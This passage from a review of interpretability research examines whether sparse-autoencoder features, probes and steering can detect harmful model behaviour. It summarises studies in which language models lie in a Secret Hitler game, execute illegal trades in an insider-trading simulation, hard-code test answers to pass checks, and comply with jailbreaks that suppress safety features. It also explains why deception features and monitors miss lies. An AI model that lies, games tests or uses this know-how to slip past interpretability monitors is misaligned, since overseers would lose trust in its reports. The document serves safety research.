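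| Internal conflict | 2 times | An admission that it could not really forget a word, after it would normally claim to have done so |

The experiments show that later layers respond to these features in ways that fit the labels, which rules out the possibility that the features respond reliably to some kind of text but have no effect. The evidence is stronger when steering agrees with a test on an ordinary run. For example, a feature for addition was among the ten with the strongest attributions when the model processed code that called an adding function. When the researchers clamped the feature to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the code as adding the numbers.

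The hate experiment has no such support from an ordinary run. Templeton and colleagues write that the result does not mean the model would say racist things when operating normally, and that they were perhaps forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist strongly. The same caution applies to the secrecy feature. The experiment shows that the model can write a plan to deceive a user if pushed hard enough, but it doesn't show whether the model ever does so unprompted, or how strongly the feature is active when the model answers ordinary questions.

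Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results, and that at extremes such as 100 times its maximum the model produced nonsense. They suspect that a feature normally works alongside several related ones, so a researcher who changes it alone has to change it more. If so, an experiment at five times the maximum is weak evidence of what the feature contributes at its usual strength. Measuring that would require ablating the feature on prompts where it activates without intervention.

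### Replications and critiques of steering

Claude 3 Sonnet was never open to outside researchers, so later tests have mostly used small open models. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and much of it worked. Turning up a coffee feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and features for sadness and lists also behaved as labelled.

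Other features were less predictable. When the researchers turned up a tennis feature to strength 1 (on a different scale from the Sonnet experiments), the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but at strengths 6 and 8 the model first named hot tea, and by 8 its grammar was breaking down. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" produced an American robin at every strength tested. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

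Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so they don't give a failure rate. They do show how steering can correct a label. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote about a casket. The feature apparently concerns the letters "coff" rather than coffee.

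A single steering run can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose label describes a model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the feature was turned up by +500, roughly a third of the usual size of the whole activation, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At +1000 the disclaimers disappeared, the opposite of what the label suggests. The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, where turning the feature down replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". In both models, the label describes the texts that activate the feature better than it predicts the feature's effects across a range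 of steering strengths.

Steering results are hard to interpret partly because features overlap. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.6, pushing 10 units along one also moves the activation 6 units along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that features with many close neighbours need a smaller push to make a model refuse when those neighbours also promote refusal. Some of the effect that researchers credit to one feature may therefore come from its neighbours. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a feature usually has side effects, and that simple statistics can predict them. However, the useful statistics differ between models and dictionaries, so an auditor could not assume that a rule found on one model would work on another.

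Steering a model strongly in almost any direction does some damage, which can be mistaken for an effect of the feature being tested. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both dangerous and safe requests. If an auditor turns up a supposed jailbreak feature and refusals disappear, the cause might be the same general damage. Steering with the feature that the researchers had selected for refusal raised refusals of dangerous requests, which is harder to explain as damage.

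Random directions are a useful comparison, but steering with them can also degrade the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that steering with random directions of matching size reduced the model's vocabulary variety by about a third. They also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, detected no failures in some runs where variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Some published steering results that passed those checks may therefore include degraded text.

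### Effects that ablation misses

Unlike steering, which can exaggerate a feature's importance, ablation can understate it. Suppose two features carry the same information and the later layers add 4·min(a₁ + a₂, 1) to a score, with both features at 1. Removing either one reduces the sum from 2 to 1, which doesn't change the score, while removing both lowers the score by 4. Attribution also fails here because the gradient is 0 for both features. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

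Ablating one feature may not remove the concept from the model's computation. The largest Sonnet dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco, so removing one leaves ten. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may hold another copy of the concept, which the ablation leaves in place. Later layers can also compensate for a missing feature by relying more on others. Since an ablation usually covers one token position, the model may also pick up the same information from a neighbouring word.

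Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed one at a push of −500, the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, it sometimes wrote grammatical sentences with placeholders in place of the ingredients or tools. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers with all three suppressed, against 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount. They conclude that the features can substitute for one another but that at least some of them are necessary. The pushes went well beyond switching the features off, so this is only indirect evidence of how the model uses them in a normal run.

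Removing features in groups would catch more of these cases, but there are too many groups to try them all. With 300 features active on a token, about the upper end for the Sonnet dictionaries, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. The auditor has to guess which features belong together, perhaps from their labels, but the labels also need testing. A null result from ablating one deception feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Researchers need to rule out such backups before concluding that a decodable concept is unused.

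Attribution and ablation also cover only the prompts that the researcher runs. In the fourth model of the earlier example, which lies only when a feature for "nobody will check this" is on, both tests give the same results as in the candid model whenever that feature is off. Steering doesn't require a prompt that turns the feature on. An auditor who forced it on during a false draft would see the model start to lie. But the dictionary would have to contain that feature, and the auditor would have to think of trying it and then find out whether ordinary use ever turns it on.

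## Concepts that models represent without acting on them

A probe can often read a concept from a language model's activations even though removing the concept barely changes what the model writes. Researchers knew this before they had feature inventories. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues reported that models encode properties of a text that their task does not require. The same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which finds the directions that a linear probe uses to read a property, removes them from the activations, and measures how much worse the model performs. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance to the task.

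Removing a property cleanly is difficult. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers have asked for removals that are complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. An incomplete removal can make a property seem unimportant, and an unselective one can make it seem important when it isn't.

A model may keep information that mattered more earlier in its training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two small Pythia models. At each checkpoint they measured how well a probe could read each concept and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to the directions the probe used. They compared this sensitivity with that for the directions from a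 control task with random labels. In the larger model, sensitivity to parts of speech and noun categories peaked early and then fell, while the probes' performance rose and then leveled off. The sensitivity remained above the control level, so these concepts probably still mattered to the model's predictions, but less than before.

### The features behind a truthfulness probe

Tiwari and colleagues took a probe for truth apart into sparse autoencoder features and tested which of them affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements such as translations and the names of inventors, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, a single direction w separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. If fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction, the probe's score on an activation x is approximately

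w · x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

so the size of w · dᵢ shows how sensitive the probe is to feature i. The researchers ranked all 16,384 features in the dictionary by this number. They then ranked them again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

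The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. They repeated this five times with 600 statements each.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, taking activation into account | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
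| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A smaller intervention can't explain the weaker effect on answers, because removing the aligned features took away more than twice as much of the activation. An auditor who tried to explain a truth probe by reading the labels of its most closely aligned features would therefore be relying on features that have fairly little influence on the answers.

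The paper's title overstates this result, though. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what the probe detects, or something that overlaps with it. Features that ranked high only for the probe still changed 6.1% of answers in the main experiment, about six times as many as random features did. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The problem is mainly with choosing features by direction alone, because a feature can point the same way as the probe and hardly ever be on. Taking activation into account recovered nearly the whole effect.

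The experiment may also be weak evidence about lying. A model that followed the instruction to answer incorrectly would have had close to 0% accuracy, but Gemma had 40%. Before the researchers removed any features, it answered "True" to 710 statements in a set of 800. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell to 33%. So the features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", and removing them did not make it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues caution that their tests do not show that these features implement a general mechanism for deception.

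The main results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. They also vary by subject. In a separate breakdown, removing the shared features changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about animal classes. The researchers tried the same method on a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, where the model writes code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. Only 26% of the probe's signal survived in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's verdicts on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations. Most of this probe's signal was missing from the feature dictionary, so ablating features could not show whether the model used it.

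### Separate routes to a probe and to the next word

Suppose a text quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and then begins a sentence about what the platform did. A model may well continue with "removed", a harmless word, although it presumably represents the abuse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to argue that explanations of the next word can leave out concepts that the model represents but does not express.

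For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score for a concept, and separately which features contributed to the model's next word. They then removed the features found only on the way to the probe, those found only on the way to the next word, or those found on both routes. In Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept, the next word changed this often:

| Concept | Probe-only features removed | Next-word-only features removed | Shared features removed |
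|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 25% | 100% | 67% |

Removing the probe-only features for toxicity cut the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next words. Removing the next-word-only features changed every next word and left the score at 101.8. The same general pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, although the truthfulness probe there was right only 55% of the time, so there was little for an ablation to remove.

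The shared features complicate Palit and colleagues' conclusion that knowing and saying rely on distinct circuits. Removing them lowered the toxicity score to 36.5, further than removing the probe-only features did, and also changed more than a third of the next words. The separation is weakest for truthfulness, the concept that matters most to someone looking for deception, because the shared features carried nearly all of the probe's signal there.

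The comparison also lacks a control that removes random features. The next-word-only sets were larger than the probe-only sets in Gemma, about four times as large for reasoning, and the researchers had selected them for their influence on the next word, so a change in the next word was to be expected when they were removed. The 0% figures are more informative, but they concern only the single most likely next word. A model could represent an insult and its response could become curt three sentences later, but this test would count the insult as unused if the next word stayed the same.

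The toxicity and truthfulness features may be closer to detectors for certain words than to concepts of abuse or truth, which would make it less surprising that a model can lose many of them and continue the sentence as before. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, one responding to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. One of the features that mattered most for truthfulness responds to place names, which helps with statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

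### Readable signals that steering could not exploit

In two other studies, steering along a readable direction failed to change behaviour as intended. However, failed steering is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model does not use a concept.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) takes its concept from a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open, and averaged the difference in Gemma 3 4B's activations at layer 18. The resulting direction ordered 91% of new pairs correctly, and 81% when the prompts went on to ask the model for a wager or an investment choice.

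Prompts with a stronger signal were followed by larger bets, mostly because the prompts also differed in other ways. Without controls, each standard deviation along the direction went with an extra 84 Swiss francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Controlling for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and a few other factors reduced the difference to about 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant.

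Steering did no better, with a median change of zero in both the wager and the stated appetite for risk at every strength tested. Steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by about 7 francs, while equally strong steering towards "open" raised it by about 12. If the direction controlled risk-taking, one should have raised the wager and the other lowered it.

Walsh and Barkett then ran a check that makes this result harder to interpret. They asked the model whether each gain or loss was settled. Without steering, it answered "realized" for 14% of prompts. Strong steering raised this to 20% in one direction and lowered it to 12% in the other. If steering hardly changes the model's answer to a question about the concept itself, its failure to change the bets is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept when betting. The steering may have been too weak or applied at the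 wrong layer, or the direction may correspond to something that merely accompanies the concept in these prompts.

The same check may provide the better evidence for presence without use. The unsteered model classified the scenarios correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, although the direction ordered four out of five pairs of the same prompts correctly. The model seems to have represented the information without using it well, even when asked. But the two figures measure slightly different things, and some of these prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake. Walsh and Barkett treat the check as diagnostic only and limit their claims about steering to this one model and layer.

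*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines multiple-choice medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong when asked repeatedly. Liu classifies a wrong answer as "overthinking" if at least six of ten attempts at the question are correct. A probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind. With both kinds weighted equally, the probe's accuracy was 62.3%. A different probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

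Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 variations of steering, and none reliably helped. The version aimed at specific kinds of error changed accuracy on 1,273 test questions by −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In the three conditions Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers but did at least as much harm as good. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where no variation changed accuracy by more than a percentage point.

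One further experiment suggests that the model does use this concept, even though it looks like another that is represented but unused. When Liu removed the overthinking direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model seems to need this direction, or something that largely overlaps with it. About 88% of the direction lies along a more general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so Liu suggests that the error signal shares space with the computation that produces right answers, and that changing one therefore disturbs the other. Liu grants that the direction might equally be part of the reasoning itself.

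Timing may matter as well. At the end of the question, before the model began to answer, the probe for overthinking was barely better than chance. Most of the signal appeared while the model was writing, which is late for preventing mistakes, though the signal can still help catch them. A related probe for correctness identified the answers most likely to be wrong, and discarding 40% of the answers on that basis raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. Liu also trained a small network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, whereas steering with fixed directions had not improved it. So the result is mainly about what one family of steering methods can achieve. Liu cites a similar case from Basu and colleagues, who could detect hazards in clinical triage almost perfectly from a model's activations but could not exploit the signal with any of four interventions.

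These four studies show that the parts of a model that make a concept readable are often not the parts that matter most to its answer. None of them gives a clean example of a safety-relevant concept that a model represents but never uses.

### Harm features that support refusal

Some concepts that would alarm an auditor affect the output in a safe way, like the general harm feature that pushed Claude 3 Sonnet towards refusing the methamphetamine request. A test that measured only whether the feature affected the output would have been positive, and an auditor might have taken that as confirmation of the danger.

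*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also finds that models represent harm and refusal at different points in the prompt. Chat software adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply should begin. Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the formatting tokens group by whether the model goes on to refuse, and the two groupings do not always match.

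The formatting tokens turn out to matter a good deal. When the researchers left them out, the models refused fewer harmful requests:

| Model | Refusals with the tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The requests were just as harmful in both conditions, so the drop suggests that the model makes part of its decision to refuse after it has read the request. Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse, which is expected if recognising harm normally leads to refusal. That result alone might mean that the harmfulness and refusal directions are the same. The researchers therefore designed a task in which harmfulness and refusal should affect the reply differently, and steering along the two directions produced opposite behaviour.

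An auditor can therefore find a strong harmfulness signal whether the model refuses or complies. A model that represents a dangerous request as harmful and refuses it is working as intended. If it represents the request as harmful but complies, the fault lies somewhere between representation and refusal. If it complies without any sign of representing the harm, it has misinterpreted what the user wants. Models with these two faults might write the same instructions, but they would need different repairs. The auditor can tell them apart by checking both the harmfulness signal and the model's response.

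### Features shared between describing and doing

Templeton and colleagues report that many Sonnet features respond to both concrete examples and abstract discussion of an idea. One such feature responds to code with security holes and also to general talk about security holes. This is good evidence that the feature represents the idea and not just a string of characters, but it also means that an auditor can't tell from the activation whether the model is explaining a vulnerability or writing one.

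In a related study, *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of text about insecure code and then asked it for ordinary programs, such as database queries, that could contain a vulnerability.

| Training data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
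| Descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, for example in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. Every output from the model trained on code with warnings included the warning, so the model had learned to write the warning and the bad code together. All six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests a small sample, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. The gap between either of these conditions and no fine-tuning is much too large to be due to a small sample.

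To see why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar examined features in a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a public dictionary for layer 20. One feature, whose label concerns patterns of code execution, activated at 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. A probe trained only on insecure code without warnings also flagged the insecure code with warnings, with full confidence. Enkhbayar concludes that describing a vulnerability and producing one are the same operation for the model.

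That goes further than the comparison allows, because the model produced insecure code in both conditions and, in one, also wrote a comment telling people not to use the code. A feature that responds to insecure code should activate in both conditions, and so should the probe. A fairer test of describing against doing would compare insecure code with a prose explanation of the same flaw. Enkhbayar used such explanations as training data but did not include them in the feature comparison. The experiment does show that an auditor could not tell from this feature's activation whether the model was offering the code as a solution or as an example of what to avoid.

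His ablation results are another reason not to treat these features as the cause of the behaviour. Enkhbayar took four other features that had been more active during insecure code and had passed a statistical filter for false discoveries, and set them to zero while the model was running. The model still wrote insecure code 88% of the time. When he held the same features at zero during further training, the rate fell to 0%. He takes this to mean that the model had other ways to produce the behaviour, which only retraining could remove. But the four features may have accompanied the insecure code without doing much to produce it, and the further training may have changed the model in some other way. He did not ablate the code-execution feature in either experiment, so its effect on what the model writes remains unknown.

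## Harmful behaviour that no labelled feature reveals

A feature-based audit can also miss harmful behaviour because the features that should flag it stay inactive. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models lie in a game and found that features labelled as deception were mostly inactive during the lies. Turning those features up or down did not stop the lying.

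### The game

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret factions. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader. Its side wins at once if the other players elect it president. In round 6, two players ask it whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The written rules forbid lying in speeches, but they also include notes that nobody enforces this and that a new president can pardon the offence. The model can admit to being a Fascist and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

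All 38 models lied at least once, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. This evidence is limited because each model played only 2 to 30 times, and Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials. The researchers also lost some records when a hosting service closed. In a variant with factions called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly said it was aligned with the Liars.

DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that models lie spontaneously, since the prompt opens by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win". The game can still be used to test deception features, even if one argues that a bluff deceives nobody when the user wrote the rules. Such a test mainly requires texts in which the model asserts something that its own prompt contradicts, and the game produces many of them.

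### Deception features during the lies

The researchers first looked at Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for that model. They searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found were inactive in most of the lies. Their labels were about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably, but a game about secret roles might well activate it whether or not the speaker is lying. The paper gives no activation rates for lies or for honest speeches, so it is hard to say how well even the secrecy feature would detect lies.

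The researchers then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's dashboard let them set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully on). In a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of the political parties, they tried more than 100 features related to deception, lying, identity, reporting, scheming and concealment. The model played the slugs' leader and kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked for at least some concepts.

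An appendix lists three exceptions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fully suppressing three features at once | Sometimes prevented lying, but badly damaged the model's coherence |
| Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" | Guilty admissions in the style of a public apology |
| Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" | Could produce lies on prompts where the model was otherwise honest |

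The confessions came from a feature whose label is about grammar, and an auditor searching for deception would have had no reason to try it. The result for three features together fits the earlier finding that features can compensate for each other, so that suppressing one at a time has little effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the abilities to lie and to play the game may be so closely linked that a model can't lose one without the other. In that case, some of the incoherent outputs may have come from disabling a feature the model needed in order to lie.

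### The insider-trading comparison

A second experiment, with a more positive result, used 149 prompts based on earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues, in which a simulated stockbroker receives an illegal tip. DeLeeuw and colleagues sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those that executed the trade, those that found it but did not execute it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. They then compared feature activations for trades and refusals, using a labelled dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and an unlabelled one for the 70-billion-parameter version. When they plotted similar activations close together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters for both models. They conclude that unlabelled features, taken together, carry a signal about compliance that was not found in the labelled deception features in the game.

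However, making an illegal trade is not lying, and none of the three categories records whether the model told its manager the truth. The features that differed most in the 8-billion-parameter model were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, trading transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these to differ between a response that places an order and one that doesn't. Each dictionary also had about 65,000 features, so with only 149 prompts some would differ a lot by chance, and the researchers report no test on new prompts. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that unlabelled features can detect lies that labelled ones miss.

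*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) comes closer to making the right comparison. It contrasts prompts that ask for truthful answers with prompts that ask for deceptive ones, and selects the features whose activations differ most, without relying on labels. At layer 16, a selected feature was active almost only under truthful instructions, while at layer 32 the pattern reversed. These features may be responding to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself. Still, a dictionary can evidently contain features that separate the two kinds of prompt, even if a search for the word "deception" would not find them.

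### Labels written from texts about deception

The simplest explanation for why the deception features did not activate during the game is that their labels were wrong. Other possible explanations are that the dictionary lacked the right features or that no single feature corresponds to lying.

A labeller usually sees only the texts that activate a feature most. In the Claude 3 Sonnet inventory, the feature for biding one's time activates on passages about characters who wait years for revenge. The feature for influence and manipulation activates on advice about staying on a boss's radar, and on the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. In these texts, someone describes or recommends devious conduct.

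A good lie doesn't describe itself as a lie. "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether it is true or false. Suppose a model has a feature that activates when a speaker contradicts what the text has already established. The texts that activate it most strongly would look like ordinary statements on many subjects. To label it correctly, the labeller would have to check each statement against its context, and might instead settle for something like "declarations of identity". An auditor searching for deception would then miss the feature, even though it is in the inventory and works.

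Templeton and colleagues found something similar when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A language model can't deliberately forget part of its input, but Sonnet answered that it had. The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that was active just before this answer. The texts that activate it most strongly include one about a character who "found himself in a terrible quandary", and the features nearest to it concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. Turning up either this feature or one for openness and honesty made the model answer that it still remembered the word.

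An auditor who checked only features labelled as deception could have missed the conflict feature. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted its role either, and they see a general dictionary's ability to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for as an advantage. They also computed directions from the same few examples without a dictionary, but they could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and steering with them usually did not change the model's behaviour as expected.

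Sonnet may not have been lying, though. It may have had no accurate representation of what it can forget, or it may have interpreted the request as a polite way of asking it not to mention the word. The steering shows that the conflict feature can produce a correct answer, but not that the feature was responding to a falsehood in the original run. The case does suggest that steering features for honesty or inner conflict would have been a suitable experiment for the game. The feature categories that DeLeeuw and colleagues list include neither, and are mostly about deceit and concealment.

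### What a dictionary leaves out

Better labels cannot help if the dictionary lacks the relevant information. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the usual score, the share of variance explained, can make the loss look much smaller than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost exactly. They fail to explain 33.0% of the remaining variance, which the paper calls content.

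The two figures are consistent because the score weights each direction by its variance. If content makes up a share s of the total variance, and the SAE misses a fraction u of the content but nothing else, then

unexplained share of the total ≈ s · u

With u = 0.33 and an unexplained share of 0.0004, the content's share of the variance, s, is about 0.0012. An SAE could therefore miss the content entirely and still appear to explain more than 99.8% of the variance. The paper's standard SAEs, with 64 features active at a time, left between 12% and 33% of the content unexplained. Letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE cut the content error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

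These figures are not directly comparable with the 35% or less that Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left unexplained, because that was a share of all the variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that published estimates of this "dark matter" often measure different things. Some of it may have a structure that a sum of a few features cannot capture well, such as a dense component spread over many dimensions. Some may come from imperfect training, including dead features that contribute nothing. Researchers who fitted a curve to the error across dictionary sizes found a part that does not shrink as dictionaries grow, and its origin remains unresolved.

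Unexplained variance matters to an auditor only if it carries information about the behaviour in question. It did for the reward-hacking probe in the previous section, which lost about three quarters of its signal in the reconstruction. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) provide the best available comparison for lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, they trained detectors on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations and on the corresponding Gemma Scope features. To estimate how much there was to detect, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and their own answer, "No", after each response. They trained a probe on half of each set of responses and tested it on the other half.

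The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Kind of lie | Ordinary activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous subjects | 0.61 | 0.61 |
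| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features preserved nearly all the information the probe could use. So the inactive features in *The Secret Agenda* probably don't mean that Gemma Scope dictionaries lose all information about lying, and the labels are a more likely explanation. The comparison is inexact because Moustafa and colleagues studied different lies and used a dictionary of 131,072 features, while DeLeeuw and colleagues used one of about 16,000. A probe can also combine weak evidence from thousands of features, none of which would deserve the label "deception". Later layers may likewise produce a lie by combining features with harmless labels, as the next section discusses.

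### Behaviour missing from the training data

A behaviour can also be too rare in a dictionary's training data to get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and their results imply a cutoff of around one mention in twelve million tokens for the largest Sonnet dictionary.

That estimate comes from single words, such as the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and nobody knows how well it applies to behaviour. But a chatbot's own strategic lies must be very rare in training data that contains no chatbot conversations in the model's own format, as was the case for the Sonnet dictionaries. The triggered behaviour of a sleeper agent may never appear in such data, and amplifying a feature for stories about betrayal would not necessarily reproduce it.

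The usual quality measures may not reveal the gap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on three language models with varying amounts of data. More data kept making the individual features of separately trained SAEs more alike, while measures of how well the SAEs functioned followed a different pattern. An SAE can therefore function well before its list of features has settled. Random data samples were better for reconstruction and for tests that intervene on the model, while deliberately varied samples often gave features that were easier to label.

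An auditor could add transcripts of the model misbehaving to the training data, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already elicited. This helps least with the hidden behaviours that an inventory was supposed to uncover. A later section describes audits of models with planted hidden objectives, which test whether an auditor can find a behaviour without knowing in advance what it is.

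### Features that other features hold down

A feature that is off on a given prompt need not be irrelevant to it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* distinguishes features that nothing in the prompt drives from features that the prompt does drive but that other active features suppress. Suppose a safety feature turns on when its total input is above 0:

| Prompt | Input from the request | Input from other features | Activation |
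|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A harmful request | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same request, presented as fiction | +3 | −4 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only activations could not tell the soup recipe from the fictional request. On the fictional request, the model might comply because storytelling features have switched off the feature that would have led to a refusal, which can happen without any harmful feature activating.

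The paper proposes a score called counterfactual activation potential, which combines how strongly a prompt drives a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often removing the feature turns a refusal into compliance. When an attacking model rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, suppression of the relevant safety features rose and their activation fell. Amplifying the suppressing features without changing the prompt also produced more harmful answers, but amplifying random features did not. This is fairly good evidence that suppression can cause compliance.

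The experiments concern features that support refusal, so they do not show whether the fictional setting of the Secret Agenda game also suppressed features for deception or for objecting to it. Checking would require calculating the inputs to features that are off, which make up about 99% of the dictionary on a typical prompt.

### Directions that steer without being readable

Some directions change what a model does even though standard tools can't read the result from its activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted directions from six models for twelve simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capital cities. For each task, he subtracted the model's average activations on prompts without worked examples from its average on prompts with them, then added the difference to the activations on new prompts. He also tried to read the correct answer from the intermediate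 layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which words are most likely at that point.

He expected to find answers that the logit lens could read but steering could not produce. This happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens could not find the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in 5 of those 10, but no method he tried could read it in the other 5.

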